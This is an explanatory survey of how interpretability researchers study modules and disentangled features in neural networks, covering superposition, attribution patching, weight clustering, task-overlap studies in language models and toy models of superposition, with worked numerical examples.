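# Modular analysis and sparse feature learning as ways to study how disentangled features form in neural networks

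## Features, modules and the difference between diagnosis and construction

Modular analysis and sparse feature learning are two ways to study how a neural network organises what it has learned. Modular analysis looks for groups of parts that serve one function. Sparse feature learning looks for individual concepts in the network's internal signals, on the assumption that each input involves only a few of the many concepts the network can represent. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. Researchers at first applied them mostly to finished networks, but since 2024 they have increasingly followed modules and features through training to see when and how these form. Some researchers now also try to make good structure form, which raises the question of whether these methods can help build structure as well as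 diagnose it.

### Neurons, weights and training

An artificial neuron takes numbers from the neurons before it, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's *activation*. Activations depend on the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer define a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons.

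Training sets the weights. A *loss function* turns the network's errors on a set of examples into a single number. The *gradient* gives the rate at which the loss would change with a small increase in each weight. *Gradient descent* moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, usually using a small batch of examples for each step, and repeats this many thousands of times. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training.

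Nothing in the training procedure refers to the network's internal organisation. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. It follows, as Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, that if two features lower the loss equally well, training does not favour either one, however different they may look to a person who later has to inspect or repair the network.

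### From neurons to features

Early interpretability work studied networks one neuron at a time, following the "Neuron Doctrine" of neuroscience, which treats the single neuron as the basic unit of structure and function. This approach ran into trouble because many neurons turned out to be *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A neuron might be active on both dates and insults. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a causal condition to the definition: changing the neuron's activation must also affect the model's behaviour with respect to both concepts. According to Sharkey and colleagues, larger units do not solve the problem, because attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between words) are also polysemantic and whole layers are too coarse.

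One common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. It cannot be the only explanation, since Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons appear even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

Suppose a layer of two neurons carries two unrelated quantities, A and B. The first neuron's activation is A + B and the second's is A − B. Each neuron responds to both quantities, so a researcher who inspects them one at a time finds two polysemantic neurons. But half the sum of the activations gives A, and half their difference gives B. Each quantity therefore has its own direction in activation space, though neither direction lines up with a neuron.

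A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, and researchers usually model it as such a direction. If *h* is the list of activations in a layer, the working assumption is

*h* ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is a fixed direction and each α is the strength of that feature on the present input. The description is *sparse* if nearly all the α's are zero on any given input. (The word also describes a network in which most weights are zero, which is a separate property.) Sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a dictionary of such directions, rely on this assumption. It is an approximation, and Barez and colleagues list several kinds of representation that it fits badly.

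A representation is *disentangled* if one can read and change each of its factors independently. The two-neuron layer qualifies because adding the same amount to both activations raises A and leaves B unchanged. A representation can therefore be disentangled even when every neuron in it mixes factors.

Reading a feature off the activations does not establish that the network uses it, which is why so much of the work on features and modules depends on interventions. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to predict a property from activations. They showed that an ordinary least-squares probe gives too much influence to directions in which the activations barely vary and which match the property only by coincidence. In a toy model and in Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, a moderate penalty on the probe's coefficients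 led it to directions that had more effect when the researchers intervened on them, but too strong a penalty made the result worse.

### Structural and functional modules

There is no agreed definition of a module. Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, find that definitions share only the idea that a whole can be broken down into parts. For neural networks, *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) separates two families of definition. A *structural* module is a group of neurons with dense connections to each other and few to the rest of the network. A *functional* module is a group of parts that serve one kind of task. A network can have either kind without the other, so dense connections within a group don't establish that it serves one kind of task.

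A network can be modular in structure without being modular in function. For example, two groups of neurons with no connections between them might both receive the same two pictures of digits and both learn to recognise both digits. The wiring is completely modular, but the groups do not divide the work between them.

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found a less contrived case. They built a network from two groups of 25 neurons and showed each group its own handwritten digit. Whether the two digits were both odd, both even or mixed decided which of them the network had to name. The groups could in principle work almost alone, since each needs to know only one thing about the other's digit, whether it is odd or even. The researchers varied *p*, the fraction of possible connections between the groups that were present. With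 two equal and internally dense groups, a standard score of structural modularity is

Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p)

which runs from 0 when every cross-connection exists to 0.5 when none does. At *p* = 0.1 the score is about 0.41, which most people would call strongly modular. Béna and Goodman nevertheless measured only weak specialization at such values. It rose sharply only as Q came close to its maximum. In a preliminary version with groups of 100 neurons, Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, saw no rise on two of their three measures until Q passed 0.49, or fewer than about one in a hundred possible cross-connections.

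In the later experiments, specialization depended not only on the wiring but also on scarce resources, such as small groups and few connections, and on how independent the two digits were. When one digit predicted the other well, the groups did not specialize. The thresholds from these toy networks will not carry over to a language model, but the experiments do show that a high Q alone is weak evidence of separate functions.

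The layer that stored A + B and A − B is modular in function but not in structure. Every input feeds both neurons, so the wiring shows no groups. Damaging either neuron harms both quantities, but damaging the *direction* for A harms only A. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found this pattern in networks trained on eleven tasks from cognitive science. Two of the tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger, have no computation in common. They tested this pair for double dissociation, a standard from neuroscience in which damage to one part impairs only the first function and damage to another part impairs only the second.

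The outcome depended on the neurons' activation function. In networks with softplus neurons, whose activations are never negative, 74% of the neurons favoured one task, and removing groups of neurons gave a dissociation score of 0.59. Networks with tanh neurons, whose activations run from −1 to 1, scored 0.00 on the same test, and earlier researchers had concluded that these networks were not modular. Saha and colleagues then searched for a rotation of the activation space that would separate the tasks, and the score rose to 0.37. It reached 0.47 when they no longer required the new axes to be perpendicular.

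The functions were therefore separable all along, though not by sorting neurons. However, the search uses examples labelled by task, so researchers can use it to confirm a division they already suspect, but it is much less useful for discovering one that nobody has thought of.

### Ablation and attribution patching

*Ablation* means disabling a part of a network and measuring what goes wrong. A researcher may set the part's activation to zero or to its average value. In *activation patching*, the researcher instead replaces the activation with one from a second input that differs from the first in one relevant respect. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) uses the sums "86 + 15" and "86 + 16" as an example pair. The researcher runs the model on the first sum, swaps in one neuron's activation from the second, and records how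 far the model's preference for 101 over 102 falls.

This takes a separate run for every neuron, which is too slow for a large model. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once from gradients. *AtP* (2024) gives the cost as two forward runs and one backward pass for each pair of inputs, however many parts the model has. If *M* is the preference score, *a* the neuron's activation on the first input and δ the difference between its activations on the two inputs, then

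exact effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimated effect = (gradient of M at a) × δ

Suppose the neuron's activation is 3 on the first sum and 1 on the second, and suppose the later layers square it, so that M = a². Patching takes M from 9 to 1, an exact effect of −8. The gradient of a² at 3 is 6 and δ is −2, so attribution patching gives −12. It finds the right sign and overstates the effect by half, because it treats a curve as a straight line. (Setting the neuron to zero gives −9, which answers a slightly different question: what the neuron contributes at all, as opposed to what it contributes to telling the two sums apart.)

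Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error in real models to this kind of curvature in the layers after the patched part. They correct for it by adding ½ × δ² × (second derivative of M). In the example, this term is ½ × 4 × 2 = 4, which changes the estimate from −12 to the exact −8. Some error remains in real networks because they are more complex than the square function in the example, but a version that applies the correction in several steps cut the error by up to 82% in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

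The reliability of the uncorrected estimate varies a lot. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports a fairly weak match with exact patching (R² = 0.27) and estimated effects that were about twice too large. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation in one robot-control model (r = 0.089). *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), however, found that just four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It makes sense to screen with the estimate, which takes less compute, and then confirm the results with real interventions.

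Han and colleagues studied six language models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each of 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning, they used attribution patching to identify the most important 0.1% of a large class of neurons. Tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. They then replaced the activations of one task's neurons and tested the models on the other tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on tasks from the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks from other domains.

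Problems about physics mention objects and problems about people mention feelings, so shared vocabulary could explain the separation. GPT-2 served as a check because it can represent such words but cannot do the reasoning, and the three kinds of reasoning did not separate in it. The modules are functional in the strict sense, since they are defined by shared use. The domains occupy the same layers, and the result does not show whether the neurons of one domain connect mainly to each other.

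### Three uses of a structural finding

The experiment by Han and colleagues is an example of *reading*, because the researchers measured trained models without changing how they were trained. Most interpretability work is reading. Sharkey and colleagues describe its usual steps as decomposing a network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the description. Reading can use causal methods, such as ablation, and still be purely diagnostic.

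A second use is *imposing a constraint* chosen in advance. Someone decides, perhaps because of earlier readings, that networks with few connections are easier to understand, and then trains a network that can have only a few. Barez and colleagues describe a method that keeps only the largest weights in each weight matrix after every training step and sets the others to zero. The limit tightens until the network reaches a sparsity fixed beforehand. The method selects weights by their size, not by whether modules or features have formed.

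In *feeding back*, by contrast, a measurement of the network's internal state becomes part of what training optimises. Fel and colleagues write the general form as

total loss = task loss + λ × ω

where ω measures how far the network's internals depart from what the designer wants and λ sets how much that counts. As the network changes, ω changes with it, and so does the push it exerts on the weights. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from a company that develops interpretability tools, borrows a distinction from control engineering to make the same point. Ordinary training resembles an open-loop system, one that acts without checking its own results, and measurement during training could close the loop. There is a cost. Training on a reading can change what the reading shows, so a low ω at the end may mean that the structure improved or only that the instrument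 stopped detecting the problem.

Imposing and feeding back are both meant to be constructive. To succeed, the intervention should change the structure in the way the finding predicted, and the network should then generalize to new inputs, adapt to new tasks or accept edits better than a comparable network trained without it. Both conditions are needed. Béna and Goodman raised structural modularity by design and got little specialization across most of the range they tested. An added penalty can also help a network generalize simply by discouraging complicated solutions, in which case the improvement is not evidence for the structural idea behind the penalty. Goodfire proposes a looser test, whether interpretability tools can make training produce the desired result. That may be enough for an engineer, but it doesn't establish whether the structure caused the result. The essay's suggestion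 to train with one set of tools and test with another would help here.

Editing is a particularly direct test of whether sub-tasks are separable. Sun and Guyon point out that changing one sub-task without damaging the others is possible only if they are separable to begin with. Locating a mechanism is no substitute for trying the edit, since Barez and colleagues warn that even a confirmed mechanism may not give reliable control over the behaviour.

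In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) present a method that uses analysis of a network to shape its training, with evidence about both structure and performance. They criticise current interpretability research for mostly describing representations and seldom evaluating them. Their method trains a second network to model regular patterns in the first, then uses the second network's loss to push the first towards activations that fit the model. They compare two networks that draw nearly the same butterfly, one trained with this addition and one without. Judged by eye, the internal patterns of the network trained with the addition follow the butterfly's symmetry more closely. They tested performance on a small language-model-style network learning division in modular arithmetic, where remainders wrap around like hours on a clock. Such networks often memorise their training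 examples long before they can solve new ones. With the addition, the median run reached 99% accuracy on unseen problems in about one-twelfth as many training steps.

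## How modules are measured and when they form

Researchers can look for structural modules by examining only the network's weights, but to find functional modules they have to run the network on tasks and see which parts are involved. The structural work reported here began in 2020 with small image classifiers, and it shows how hard it is to tell a module from a chance pattern.

### Clustering the weights

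*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) treats a network as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Each input pixel, neuron and output is a point. Each line joins two points in adjacent layers, and its strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. A weight of −4 therefore counts as much as a weight of 4, since both give one neuron a large influence on the other.

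The next step is to divide the neurons into *k* groups, X₁ to Xₖ, and score the division. The score is the *normalized cut*, or n-cut:

n-cut = W(X₁)/vol(X₁) + W(X₂)/vol(X₂) + … + W(Xₖ)/vol(Xₖ)

W(X) is the total strength of the connections that leave group X. The volume, vol(X), is the sum of the connection strengths at each neuron in the group, so a connection inside the group counts twice, once for each end. A low n-cut means that most of the connection strength stays inside the groups. Dividing by the volume prevents a good score from cutting off just one weakly connected neuron.

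Suppose a network has two neurons, *a* and *b*, in one layer and two more, *c* and *d*, in the next. The weight from *a* to *c* is 4 and the weight from *b* to *d* is −4. The other two weights, from *a* to *d* and from *b* to *c*, are both 1. Each neuron then has lines with a total strength of 5. If the groups are {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *d*}, lines with a total strength of 2 cross between them and each group has a volume of 10, so

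n-cut = 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4

Putting *a* with *d* and *b* with *c* cuts the two strong lines instead and gives 8/10 + 8/10 = 1.6. Grouping the neurons by layer cuts every line and gives 2, the worst possible score for two groups.

Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives a probability, which is easier to interpret. Suppose we pick a group at random and then pick one of the line ends in it, with stronger lines more likely to be picked. The probability is the chance that the line crosses into another group. In the example, it is 0.4/2, or 20%.

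Checking every possible division of a real network would take too long, so Filan and colleagues used an approximate method, *spectral clustering*. It uses the graph to assign each neuron coordinates that place strongly connected neurons near each other, then groups neurons that are close together. Most of their experiments used 12 groups.

A score needs a baseline, because any uneven set of weights will contain some clusters by chance. Filan and colleagues used two. *Absolute* clusterability is a low n-cut, which they compared with the n-cut of untrained networks. For *relative* clusterability, they made 50 copies of the trained network with the weights shuffled within each layer, and checked whether the trained network had a lower n-cut than the copies.

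Shuffling changes the positions of the weights but not their values. The two strong weights in the four-neuron example can be placed in six ways. In two of these, every neuron has one strong connection and the best n-cut is 0.4. In the other four, both strong connections share a neuron and the best n-cut is about 1.1. The original network has the lower n-cut, so it is as clusterable as its weights allow.

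### Clusters appear with learning

The main experiments used fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, trained to classify small images of handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothes (Fashion-MNIST). After training, Filan and colleagues *pruned* the networks by training them further while setting weights to zero, until 90% were zero. They chose pruning because pressure to use few connections may be one reason biological networks are modular. They also trained some networks with *dropout*, which switches off random neurons at each step, or with an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute size of the weights to the loss.

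Untrained networks had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4. The table gives average results for digits and for a set of random images.

| Training | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no pruning | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Digits, pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Digits, pruning and dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Digits, pruning and L1 penalty | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
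| Random images, not learned, pruning | 9.34 | 9.33 | 0 of 10 |
| Random images, memorised, pruning | 8.75 | 9.15 | 10 of 10 |

Pruning lowers the n-cut a lot, but it lowers the n-cut of the shuffled copies almost as much, since a graph with few connections is easier to divide. The gap between the two is a better measure of modularity, and it grows from about 0.15 without pruning to 0.3 with pruning and 0.9 with pruning and dropout. The effect of dropout is surprising because one would expect it to make neurons spread their connections widely. *Clustering units in neural networks*, which measured modularity from activity instead of weights, also found that dropout raised it sharply.

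The L1 result shows that an n-cut can be misleading on its own. The shuffled copies were far more clusterable than the trained network, probably because the penalty leaves a few strong weights that form nearly separate pieces when shuffled. The trained network, however, has to keep its pieces connected.

Even the most clusterable networks in the table are not very modular. An n-cut of 8.35 over 12 groups means roughly 70% of the connection strength runs between groups, compared with about 86% in an untrained network. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), the first version of this work, which the 2021 paper replaced, calls such networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

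Training on random images tests whether clusters are just a by-product of changing the weights many times. Each image had random pixels and a random label. With 60,000 images, the networks could not learn the labels and stayed at chance accuracy, 10%. Their n-cuts were the same as those of untrained networks before pruning and matched those of their shuffled copies after pruning. Training for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 20 made no difference. When Filan and colleagues cut the set to 3,000 images and trained for longer, the networks memorised every label, and all ten were more clusterable than all their shuffled copies.

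So the clusters form as networks learn. But the networks in the last row could only memorise arbitrary labels, and their gap to the shuffles (0.4) was at least as large as in networks that had learned to recognise digits. Clusterability therefore cannot show that a network has divided a problem into meaningful parts.

Two further experiments tested what kind of task produces clusters. In the first, each picture contained two digits side by side. Some networks had to name the digit when both halves showed the same one, and others had to add two different digits and give the last digit of the sum. Addition should favor networks that process the halves separately, and after pruning, the gap between trained and shuffled networks was much larger for addition (0.7 against 0.1). The difference between the tasks nearly disappeared when pictures of clothes replaced the digits. In the second experiment,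 the training data mixed digits with pictures of lines to count. If different regions of the network handled different kinds of input, the mixture should have produced more clustering than either dataset alone, but the n-cut fell between the values for the two datasets.

The findings also carry over unevenly to other networks. After pruning, small convolutional networks, which scan an image with the same small filters at every position, were no more clusterable than their shuffles. Six large published image classifiers each beat at least 99 of 100 shuffles, but sometimes by very little. ResNet-50, for example, scored 4.13 against an average of 4.19 for its shuffles. The results also depend on the number of groups, since with two groups instead of 12, none of 40 pruned networks beat all their shuffles.

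None of this shows what a cluster does. The 2020 version tested this by damaging clusters in a network trained on images of clothing. It disabled the part of a cluster that lay in one layer and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from disabling each of 100 random sets of the same number of neurons. Some parts clearly mattered more than random sets, but many were tiny or made little difference. The paper warns that it provides almost no understanding of the function of any particular module. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) reports that training for clusterability reduces accuracy and does not reliably produce specialized modules.

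### When a structural module specializes

In Béna and Goodman's two-module networks, the modules specialized strongly only when almost no connections ran between them. The 2025 study measured specialization in three ways: by reading each digit from a module's activations, by disabling a module, and by holding one digit fixed while varying the other to see how similar the module's activations stayed. All three measures gave broadly the same result.

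The factor that most affected specialization depended on how the modules received their inputs. When each module received only its own digit, the number of connections between the modules mattered most, because the other digit could reach a module only through them. When both modules received both digits, module size mattered most. A large module could recognise both digits by itself, and the modules began to divide the work when they became too small to do so. They also specialized more when they had to recognise letters drawn from two separate sets, since skill at one set is then less useful for the other.

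The way the networks produced their output also mattered. In some networks the two modules competed to produce the answer, and often one module ended up determining every answer while the other supplied it with information. The measures rate this as weak specialization because the first module needs information about both digits. The modules still divide the work, but not in the way the researchers were looking for. Any functional measure has this limitation, since it can detect only the kinds of function it tests for.

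Specialization also changed over the few steps the network took to process a single input. It dropped as soon as densely connected modules began to communicate, and it kept falling if the images were noisy, so that each step brought new information. When only one digit was visible, both modules came to represent it, then switched to representing their own digits once the second appeared. A module can therefore appear specialized or shared depending on when the researcher measures it.

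### Grouping neurons by what they do

The alternative is to ignore the connections and group neurons by function. Two neurons can be considered similar if they respond to the same inputs, or if changing them has the same effect on the output. *Clustering units in neural networks* compared several measures of each type in small networks. Measures of the same type mostly produced similar groups, but the groups based on inputs had little in common with those based on outputs, so there may be no single correct way to divide a network into functional modules.

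Han and colleagues found their four domains using attribution patching, which gives a neuron a high score only if it both responds to the difference between two prompts and affects the answer.

Of the 46 tasks, 8 are on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. In one social task, Ali has just won a competition in one version of the prompt and lost it in the other, and the model has to say how Ali feels. A task counted for a model only if the model answered both versions correctly at least 60% of the time. Guessing would get both right 25% of the time.

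For each pair of tasks, Han and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks within a domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains. If each list has 2,000 neurons, two tasks share roughly 460 neurons within a domain and about 120 across domains, while two random lists would share about two. The domains are therefore only partly separate, since even tasks from different domains share many more neurons than expected by chance.

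The gap between within-domain and across-domain overlap also depends on how many neurons are counted. When each list held the top 0.05% of neurons, the overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across domains. At 5%, the ratio was only 1.4. Some of this decline is inevitable, since longer lists drawn from the same pool must overlap more, but it also suggests that the specialized neurons are a small group at the top of the ranking. A clustering method that used only the overlaps, without the domain labels, sorted the tasks into nearly the same four domains, with an agreement score of 0.78 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

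The average losses under ablation don't show how much the domains differed. Replacing the activations of neurons from one language task lowered accuracy by 20.4 percentage points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on tasks in other domains. The corresponding losses were 32.0 and 3.0 points for formal reasoning, and 16.0 and 4.1 points for physical reasoning. Social reasoning had the smallest gap, with losses of 7.9 and 2.0 points, and that gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

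The size of these losses depends heavily on the method. Han and colleagues gave the selected neurons the activations they would have had on the other version of the problem, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In one model they also set the neurons to their average activation, which only removes information. The loss within formal reasoning then fell from 32.9 to 8.0 points, and within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. Losses were still larger on tasks from the same domain than on other tasks, so the separation remains, but the neurons are less essential than one would conclude from the larger losses.

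### Following a partition through training

Han and colleagues studied finished models, so they could not say when the domains separate. Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, trained Pythia-410M, a small language model with 410 million parameters, from scratch and ran attribution patching at every training step. They used 14 tasks modelled on those of Han and colleagues: eight on language, four on physics and two on other people's mental states. For each task, they listed the top 983 neurons, or 1% of the total. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the share of one task's list that also appeared on the other's. Han and colleagues used a different formula and lists of a different length, so the two papers' percentages are not comparable.

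The main result comes from two nearly identical grammar tasks, in which the model has to choose a singular or plural noun after a word such as "that" or "those". One task uses regular nouns (boy, boys) and the other irregular ones (axis, axes). At step 0, when the weights were still random, the two lists already shared 15.3% of their neurons, compared with 1% expected by chance. Li and Li prefer a stricter baseline of 4.2%, the average overlap at step 1 between these tasks and a third version with an adjective before the noun ("this bad dish"). The overlap was about 3.6 times this baseline. It was also nearly the same in networks that started from different random weights, so it must come from the prompts and the design of the network rather than from a particular set of starting weights.

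The position of the measurement may explain much of this. Li and Li applied attribution patching at the last word before the answer. In the regular and irregular tasks, that word is "that" or "those", which is the word that differs between the two versions of the prompt, so even the first layer receives different inputs. With an adjective in between, the last word is the same in both versions, and so is the first layer's input at that position. This fits their finding that about 40% of the neurons on the first two lists came from the first layer, while none on the third list did. Li and Li leave the cause open, because inserting a random word did not remove the first-layer neurons the way an adjective did.

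Training then raised the overlap in two jumps. The overlap stayed between 13% and 16% until step 18, rose by about 7 percentage points in a single step, and then fluctuated between 24% and 44%. At step 80 it rose by another 15 points and reached 53% to 61%. A second training run showed the same pattern, with jumps around steps 24 and 75.

The two tasks shared more neurons over time, but which neurons they shared kept changing. Of the roughly 520 neurons shared at step 80, only 165 had also been shared at step 24. More than 1,100 neurons joined or left the shared set at least three times. From one step to the next, however, more than half of the neurons on each task's own list stayed there. A researcher who compares only two checkpoints could easily miss this turnover and mistake the shared set for a stable group.

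The model made almost no progress on the physics tasks during this period, and their neurons overlapped with each other about as much as with those of other domains (a median ratio of 1.02). The one exception was at steps 19 to 23, when the elasticity and buoyancy tasks suddenly shared many neurons and then separated again. Li and Li conclude that modular structure appears only in a domain that the model is learning. The evidence fits this conclusion but is thin, because the structure in the language tasks is mostly the overlap between two nearly identical tasks. Li and Li have preregistered a prediction for a model with 2.8 billion parameters, which should be large enough to learn the physics tasks.

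The jumps occur within roughly the first 80 training steps, and the extended measurements stop at step 165, while training normally runs for many thousands of steps. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, was still rising from its low starting value during this period. It is not known whether the partition lasts to the end of training or whether later jumps rearrange it.

It is also not known what triggers the jumps. The rising learning rate is an obvious candidate, but it more than tripled between the two jumps, while the jumps only a little more than doubled in size. This is evidence against a simple proportional effect, though Li and Li did not vary the learning rate to test this. They list three other candidates: some internal threshold, a shift in how much gradient the competing groups of neurons receive, and a series of similar texts in the training data. Both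 runs read the data in the same order but jumped about five steps apart, so a single batch of text is an unlikely cause. Training on the data in a different order would be a simple test of the third candidate.

The second jump may also be less unusual than it looks. Li and Li find that it is 20 times the normal step-to-step fluctuation in the quiet period before step 18, but only 6 times the fluctuation over the whole run. Around step 115, the overlap also fell by 15 points and recovered almost at once, for reasons nobody has explained, so a jump of this size does not prove a lasting change.

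### Does overlap before training undermine the functional measure?

A random network has no skills, so neurons that two tasks share at step 0 cannot form a learned module. If attribution patching finds such overlap, some of the overlap in trained models may not be learned either. Many of the tasks used by Han and colleagues are very similar. Three of the language tasks concern nouns after "this" or "those", several of the arithmetic tasks are the same sums written in digits or in words, and seven of the nine physics tasks share one template. These similarities probably account for part of the 12.9% overlap within domains.

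Han and colleagues give a partial answer by running GPT-2 on all 46 tasks as a control, to test whether similar wording alone could produce the domains. GPT-2 answered both versions of a language problem correctly 77% of the time, but only 3% to 9% of the time for the three kinds of reasoning. That is worse than guessing, because it tended to give the same answer to both versions. Its overlap within domains was 2.7 times its overlap across domains, compared with about 4.3 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was barely distinguishable from chance.

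The GPT-2 result is good evidence, but GPT-2 is not quite the right control. It is a trained model, so the result is not direct evidence about step 0. It is also hundreds of times smaller than the large models, and if its responses to two prompts barely differ, attribution patching has little to measure. The absence of reasoning modules in GPT-2 could therefore partly be a failure to detect them. The direct test would be to run the same analysis on one of the six large models with its weights reset to random values, which Han and colleagues did not do.

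Li and Li's physics tasks share a template, but in a model that had not learned them, they overlapped no more with each other than with tasks from other domains, so the shared template did not create a module there. The high overlap at step 0 was limited to two tasks with almost the same sentence structure, and it disappeared when an adjective separated the two key words.

Han and colleagues also compared the neuron overlaps with the similarity of the prompts. Grouping the tasks by sentence meaning, as measured with a separate language model, recovered the four domains much less well than grouping them by shared neurons (0.39 against 0.78). When they controlled for this similarity, belonging to the same domain still predicted shared neurons, although the effect was weaker than when they controlled for cruder measures of similarity.

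The functional measure is therefore still evidence that large models separate these domains. But because similar tasks can overlap before training, a raw overlap between two of them can't be treated as a module. The most convincing cases involve tasks that look different, such as arithmetic and computer code, which share many more neurons with each other than either shares with physical reasoning. Studies that follow modules through training need to measure the overlap between every pair of tasks at step 0, so that they can count only the change.

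### Interference or accident

Han and colleagues propose that modules form in language models because they prevent *interference*. Predicting the next word of a detective story, for example, may require reasoning about motives and about the path of a bullet at the same moment, and the two would get mixed up if they used the same neurons. Interference could also arise during learning, when a weight change that improves one skill damages another that depends on the same weights. One explanation for modules in the brain is that using few neurons at a time saves energy, but Han and colleagues point out that this cannot explain modules in language models, because nothing in the training objective penalises active neurons.

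The rival explanation is that the final arrangement is a historical accident. Small random differences early in training give some neurons a head start on a task, and later training builds on that advantage.

Li and Li argue that interference cannot be the origin of the partition, because the overlap exists before any learning. This argument does not work as it stands, because avoiding interference is supposed to explain why different skills use separate neurons, whereas the overlap at step 0 shows that two nearly identical tasks share them. Their other evidence is more relevant. In one run, the two grammar tasks began to pull their shared neurons in conflicting directions as the shared set grew, and the conflict eased after some neurons dropped out, as one would expect if training removes interference. In the second run, the conflict was much weaker and no large group of neurons dropped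 out, yet the same two jumps occurred, so this kind of conflict is evidently not necessary for them.

They also looked for signs of competition. The neurons shared by the regular and irregular tasks received more than twice as much gradient as those of the adjective task. But the training algorithm rescales gradients before it changes the weights, and the weight changes were about equal in both groups, so the gradient imbalance does not explain why the adjective task lagged behind.

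Some of the details are accidental, such as the exact timing of the jumps, which differed between the two runs. The broad pattern seems much less accidental, since the overlap between the two grammar tasks began at almost the same level from different random starts. On a larger scale, the six models Han and colleagues studied come from four families with different designs, yet they largely agree on which tasks share neurons (an average rank correlation of 0.70). The models presumably learned from similar text, so their agreement could reflect the data as much as any general advantage of modules.

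Béna and Goodman's experiments suggest that capacity matters too, since scarce resources led their modules to specialize. This fits the interference account, because skills are more likely to interfere with each other in a small network, but that account leaves out limited capacity as a condition. If capacity matters, a larger language model should separate its domains less than a smaller one at the same level of skill. The six models that Han and colleagues studied are a poor test of this prediction because they differ in much more than size. Training one design at several sizes on the same text, with several random starts for each, would show whether capacity matters and how much of the arrangement is due to chance.

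## How separate features form in small networks

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a large language model, so researchers cannot directly check whether a measurement has found the right ones. They can check this in small networks, where they can invent the input features themselves or choose a task simple enough to work out the whole algorithm the network learns. They can then watch the structure form and change one condition at a time.

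### A toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. Each input *x* contains *n* numbers, one per feature. Every number is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and rebuilds it:

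h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

*W* is a table of weights with one column per feature, and column Wᵢ is the direction that represents feature *i* in the narrow layer. The second step uses the same weights in reverse, adds an adjustable number to each output (the *bias*, b), and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is the squared difference between *x* and x′, with errors counting more for features that the experimenter has made more important.

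With five features and two dimensions, the solution depends on how sparse the features are. When features are usually active, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features as two pairs that point in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five in a pentagon. The last two solutions are examples of superposition, because they store more features than there are dimensions.

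The smallest possible case, two equally important features in one dimension, shows why sparse inputs favour this. The network can keep one feature and drop the other, or it can store both on opposite sides of zero, so that h = x₁ − x₂. If only the first feature is active, at 0.7, then *h* is 0.7 and the outputs are ReLU(0.7) = 0.7 and ReLU(−0.7) = 0, which is exactly right. Errors occur only when both are active. Values of 0.7 and 0.5 give *h* = 0.2, and the network wrongly returns 0.2 and 0. If each feature is active with probability *p*, the average losses are

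one feature dropped: p/3 − p²/4

both features stored: p²/3

The first formula assumes that the network fills in the average value of the missing feature. When both features are always active, dropping one gives a loss of 0.083 and storing both gives a loss of 0.333. When each is active 10% of the time, the losses are 0.031 and 0.003. Storing both is better whenever *p* is below about 57%, because it causes errors only when both features are active at once, and this becomes rare faster than the features themselves do.

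The ReLU is essential because without it, the second output in the first example would be −0.7 instead of 0. Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

### How much of a dimension each feature gets

Elhage and colleagues define the *dimensionality* of a feature as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

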